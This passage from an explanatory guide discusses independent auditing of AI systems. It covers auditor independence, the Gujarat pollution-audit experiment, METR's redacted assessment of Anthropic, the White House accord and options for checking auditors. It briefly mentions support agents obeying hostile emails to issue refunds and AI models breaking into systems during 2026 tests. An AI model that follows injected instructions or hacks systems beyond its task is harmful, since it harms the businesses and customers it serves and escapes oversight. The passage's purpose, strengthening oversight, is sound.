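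The retailer may lose time if its supplier discovers the leak. Under the GDPR, a supplier that processes data on the retailer's behalf must report a breach to the retailer without undue delay, but the regulation sets no deadline in hours. The retailer's contract with the supplier should set one, such as 24 hours, and name a contact who answers the phone at weekends.

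## Appointing outside auditors and keeping them independent

The retailer's internal auditors could do most of the work described so far, such as submitting test refunds, counting the unapproved ones and running a shutdown drill. They also know the business better than any outside auditor. But the retailer pays their salaries, so customers and regulators have little reason to trust their findings. The companies that build AI models have the same problem on a larger scale.

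### What an outsider adds

Brundage and colleagues think AI developers' own checks fall short for two reasons. Close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts, and companies in a hurry to launch push safety staff to check less or sign off early. Outsiders are less exposed to both problems and can also carry lessons from one company to the next. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

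In May 2026, for example, the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

An outsider can also compare what a company publishes with what it knows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little indication of how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the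 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside auditors have disadvantages too. They may spend their first week learning how refunds work, and they depend on the company to show them where to look. The retailer can combine the strengths of inside and outside auditors by having internal audit do most of the testing and an outside firm repeat part of it.

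Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has also been audited. That seems right for a claim about how often the support agent obeys hostile emails, but it is too strong for the claim that hostile emails can't cost more than $5,000 in a day, because that limit depends on the payment software.

### Four terms to settle before signing

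| Term | Arrangement that invites a clean report | Better arrangement at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects and pays | The head of customer service picks the cheapest bidder | The board's audit committee chooses, and fixes the fee before work starts |
| What access the auditor gets | Policies, screenshots and a demonstration | Live settings, raw logs, and interviews without a manager in the room |
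| Who may edit the report | Management approves the draft | Management may correct facts, but the auditor decides what to change |
| Who reads it in full | The manager whose system the auditor examined | The whole audit committee, and a regulator on request |

The head of customer service shouldn't hire the auditor because that manager is responsible for the support agent and will have to pay for repairs. The board is a better choice because it has more reason to want bad news early. The choice matters even more when a supplier commissions the audit, since the supplier mainly wants something to show its customers.

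Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company and use standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. They want a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to go easy on it.

### What happened when polluters chose their own auditors

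The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure its pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years. Auditors could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and they risked losing their certificate if they filed a false report. Some were presumably still making up the numbers, since both auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

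Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private audit firm. The researchers picked half the plants in each region at random and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
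- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how well the readings matched the agency's.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

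Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%.

Auditors in the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Auditors in the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closes 50% to 70% of that gap.

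Many auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and the same auditor reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new arrangement, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They have some weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy in the second year helped on its own.

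### What carries over to AI

A supplier that pays for an audit of its support agent creates the same conflict of interest as the plants did, because it can choose another firm next year if it dislikes the result. The Gujarat rules on auditor qualifications and rotation, which were much like the safeguards people now propose for AI auditors, did little good while the plants controlled the fee.

The repeat visits should also carry over, at least for tests with a definite result. Suppose an auditor reports 50 tests of the retailer's refund controls but invented 10 of them. A second firm that repeats 10 of the 50 at random has about a 92% chance of picking at least one invented test. The second firm should also ask for the original records, because a repeat might happen to give the same result as an invented test. An auditor who expects these checks has a good reason to do the tests.

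Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. A second team can check a pollution reading a fortnight later, but many conclusions about AI systems rest on judgement, and two competent, honest auditors may disagree about whether a provider's safeguards are adequate. An AI system may also have changed by the time the second team arrives, so the company needs to keep the old version. Gujarat had enough audit firms to assign them at random, but few organisations can assess the most advanced models.

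The biggest difference is probably the regulator. Plants in Gujarat had to be audited, and the regulator could fine them or shut them down. If a voluntary AI audit turns out badly, the company may be free to ignore the report. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Still, the experiment is good evidence against assuming that professional reputation will keep an auditor honest when the client controls the fee.

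### Auditing the company that builds the model

The retailer's supplier depends on a model developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer's whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its information security and how its managers make safety decisions. A model can do harm before anyone outside the developer has access to it, as happened with the break-ins during tests in 2026.

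Their proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the system
- theft of models or user data, or tampering with them
- social harms that emerge through use, such as addiction to AI.

In each area, the auditor checks the company's claims and judges its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors should be free to choose their own measures, because the company could otherwise choose tests it knows it will pass.

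Outside auditors need a great deal of access. Depending on the audit, they might need to inspect a model's internal workings, its training process, the division of computing power between projects and the records of management decisions. They would also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If some material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system might analyse it and give the auditors a summary, though they would have to trust the summary.

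Brundage and colleagues sort these audits into four AI Assurance Levels. Each level reflects how much confidence an audit can justify, so a company could undergo a level 2 audit and still get a terrible report.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What readers still take on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with some non-public information | Much of what the company tells the auditor | The best of current practice; the recommended baseline for all frontier developers |
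| 2 | Risks across the company, with greater access to non-public information | Less of what the company says | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with more direct checks | Fewer assumptions than at level 2, but the company might still deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The same range, in enough depth to expose deliberate deception | The auditor's competence and honesty | Not yet feasible |

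Suppose a provider claims that it suspends any account within an hour of detecting an attempt to write ransomware. At level 1, an auditor might test the detector and accept the provider's figures on response times. At level 2, the auditor might calculate response times from the provider's raw records and interview the staff on duty. A level 4 auditor would have to rule out that the provider had prepared those records for the audit or routed some customers' requests around the detector. No one currently has a reliable way to do that for a company with millions of users.

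Higher levels take more time and money because the auditor verifies more claims directly. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to develop the methods for levels 3 and 4. They also want a company's directors, executives and, in some cases, regulators to receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

The proposal's contributors know the field well, but they include staff of METR and of AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, and both organisations could get more work if developers adopted these levels. The levels are only for developers, so the retailer can't get one for its support agent, but it can ask which level of audit the model's developer has been through, and when.

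### How redaction limits what readers can check

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research rather than misuse, but the terms of access would raise the same questions in a security audit.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Its team did the work of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 27 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access "unprecedented".

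METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers can't check most of the reasons behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The terms of access let Anthropic redact anything not already public. The evaluators write that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its confidential information from helping competitors move faster.

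Results from a benchmark index, a score that combines many tests of a model's abilities, are still public. They imply a speed-up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, which means Anthropic would make between about 13 and 35 months of progress in a year, measured at its old pace. To narrow that range, readers would need the evidence that METR saw but couldn't publish, such as estimates of algorithmic progress.

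METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR's conclusion may still be right, but other outsiders can't check it against that evidence and have to decide how far they trust METR.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to its competitors, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason. To guard against this, METR had sensibly negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

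Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. An audit contract should require the final report to list every change in scope and who asked for it.

The retailer needs similar terms with its suppliers. A supplier has good reason to remove the wording of an attack that still works, or the names of its staff, from an audit report. But if the report reads "[redacted] of 500 attacks obtained a refund", the retailer can't tell how often the attacks worked. The contract could allow redactions only for listed reasons, require each one to be marked, and let a second auditor read the full report and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the complete text of METR's report.

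### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees. It writes that an evaluator should have expertise and should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

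Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some such employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

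The point about authority is stronger, because bank supervisors have a legal right to enter, while METR's staff need the company's permission. METR admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. During the November assessment, one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic, and later declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A waiting period like the one Brundage and colleagues recommend would have prevented this conflict, but it might also make it harder to recruit the few people with the right skills.

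On the other hand, METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. METR has also twice published conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's own, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. It seems financially independent but still reliant on Anthropic for access, and a company that controls an auditor's access has some of the same power as one that controls its fee.

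### The White House accord

Outside scrutiny of this kind may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, after the year's break-ins by AI models, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company would have:

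1. internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer is well designed, because auditors who report straight to directors don't depend on managers to pass on bad news.

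The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX:

| Due by | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Its own team watching over model safety, a contract with an outside auditor, and a published roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
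| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls and, as an aim only, a board committee meeting at which independent directors check compliance |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company that signs a contract on December 31 has met its commitment even if the auditor hasn't started work. Auditors will also be appointed a month before the standards are issued. They may have to start without criteria, or help write the standards they will later apply, in which case they will be judging their own work.

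Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain customers from stricter rules on qualifications.

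Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's third layer, which calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to carry out "independent assessments". This wording doesn't explain what "independent" means, so a firm that designed a company's controls in October might call itself independent in January. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit their own work to outside review.

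### The case for letting companies regulate themselves

The accord creates no legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

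There are reasonable arguments for this. The companies know their models better than any regulator does, and they can change a standard in weeks when a new kind of attack appears. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after its signature, which is faster than most legislation. Strict rules could also harm small developers. Desai, who wants firmer standards, warns that an expensive process would shut them out. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law later.

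Self-regulation works less well when careful companies pay for checks that careless ones skip. If a thorough audit costs a developer $5 million and delays a launch by a month, a competitor that hires a more lenient auditor avoids both the expense and the delay. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that patchy participation could put responsible developers at a disadvantage. Self-regulation also needs someone who can notice when a company breaks its promises. The accord's signatories choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the auditors' tests.

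### What state law adds

In the United States, some of the firmer requirements come from the states. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it.

SB 53, the weaker law that followed, relies on disclosure and doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. The largest developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Customers can at least use these disclosures to compare developers and see which ones make little use of outsiders.

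California's privacy rules are more likely to affect the retailer. They require yearly cybersecurity audits from many large businesses, including those that process the personal information of at least 250,000 Californians. Businesses with annual revenue above $100 million must complete their first audit by April 2028. The audits aren't designed for AI, but it would be hard to justify excluding a support agent that can open every customer's account.

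The auditor can be an employee, so an outside audit isn't strictly required. But an internal auditor must be independent of the security programme and report to an executive who doesn't run it. The findings also can't rest mainly on what management says, a rule that would improve many outside audits too.

### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation is one of the three main ways to make auditors more trustworthy. A recognised body checks an auditor's skills and impartiality, and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme for AI auditors with several tiers and specialities, since a person who can test a model's hacking ability may know little about auditing a board. The industry could set this up fairly quickly without a new law. The accreditor must also be independent, and AIUC-1 is weak here because its owner accredits its auditors.

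Accreditation alone is not enough. It can keep out auditors who don't know how to do the work, but it does much less about competent auditors who have a reason not to do it properly. The state of Gujarat certified its environmental auditors and could strike them off, and they still falsely passed 29% of readings.

A public body could go further by inspecting the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. It could also repeat a random share of all auditors' tests, as the agency in Gujarat did.

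Under this model, the company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted the 2002 law that created the PCAOB to make companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require this. They knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. A public body for AI would also need a law, a budget and staff with skills that AI companies pay highly for.

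The third option is for insurers to choose the auditor, since they pay the claims and so have a reason to want an honest audit. The company could then no longer shop around for a lenient one. This would work best for losses that are fairly common and not too large.

Suppose a good audit costs $30,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 5% to 3%. If the policy pays out $2 million, the audit saves the insurer $40,000 a year on average and is worth buying. If the policy is capped at $1 million, the audit saves only $20,000 and the insurer will skip it, even if the same incident would cost third parties $20 million and the audit would save them $400,000 a year on average. Insurers therefore have too little reason to pay for audits against the largest harms, and some exclude harm from AI altogether.

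A public body that repeats tests at random is probably the strongest of the three options, because it is closest to an arrangement that worked in a controlled experiment. Accreditation could start sooner and would make that body's work easier. Insurers can help with ordinary losses, such as fraudulent refunds.

The retailer doesn't have to wait for any of them. Its audit committee can appoint an outside firm for a fixed term of three years, at a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The committee can also keep the sole power to dismiss the firm. It can then pay a second firm to repeat a fifth of the tests, chosen at random after the first firm hands in its results. If the main audit includes 50 tests at $800 each, repeating 10 of them adds $8,000 to a bill of $40,000.
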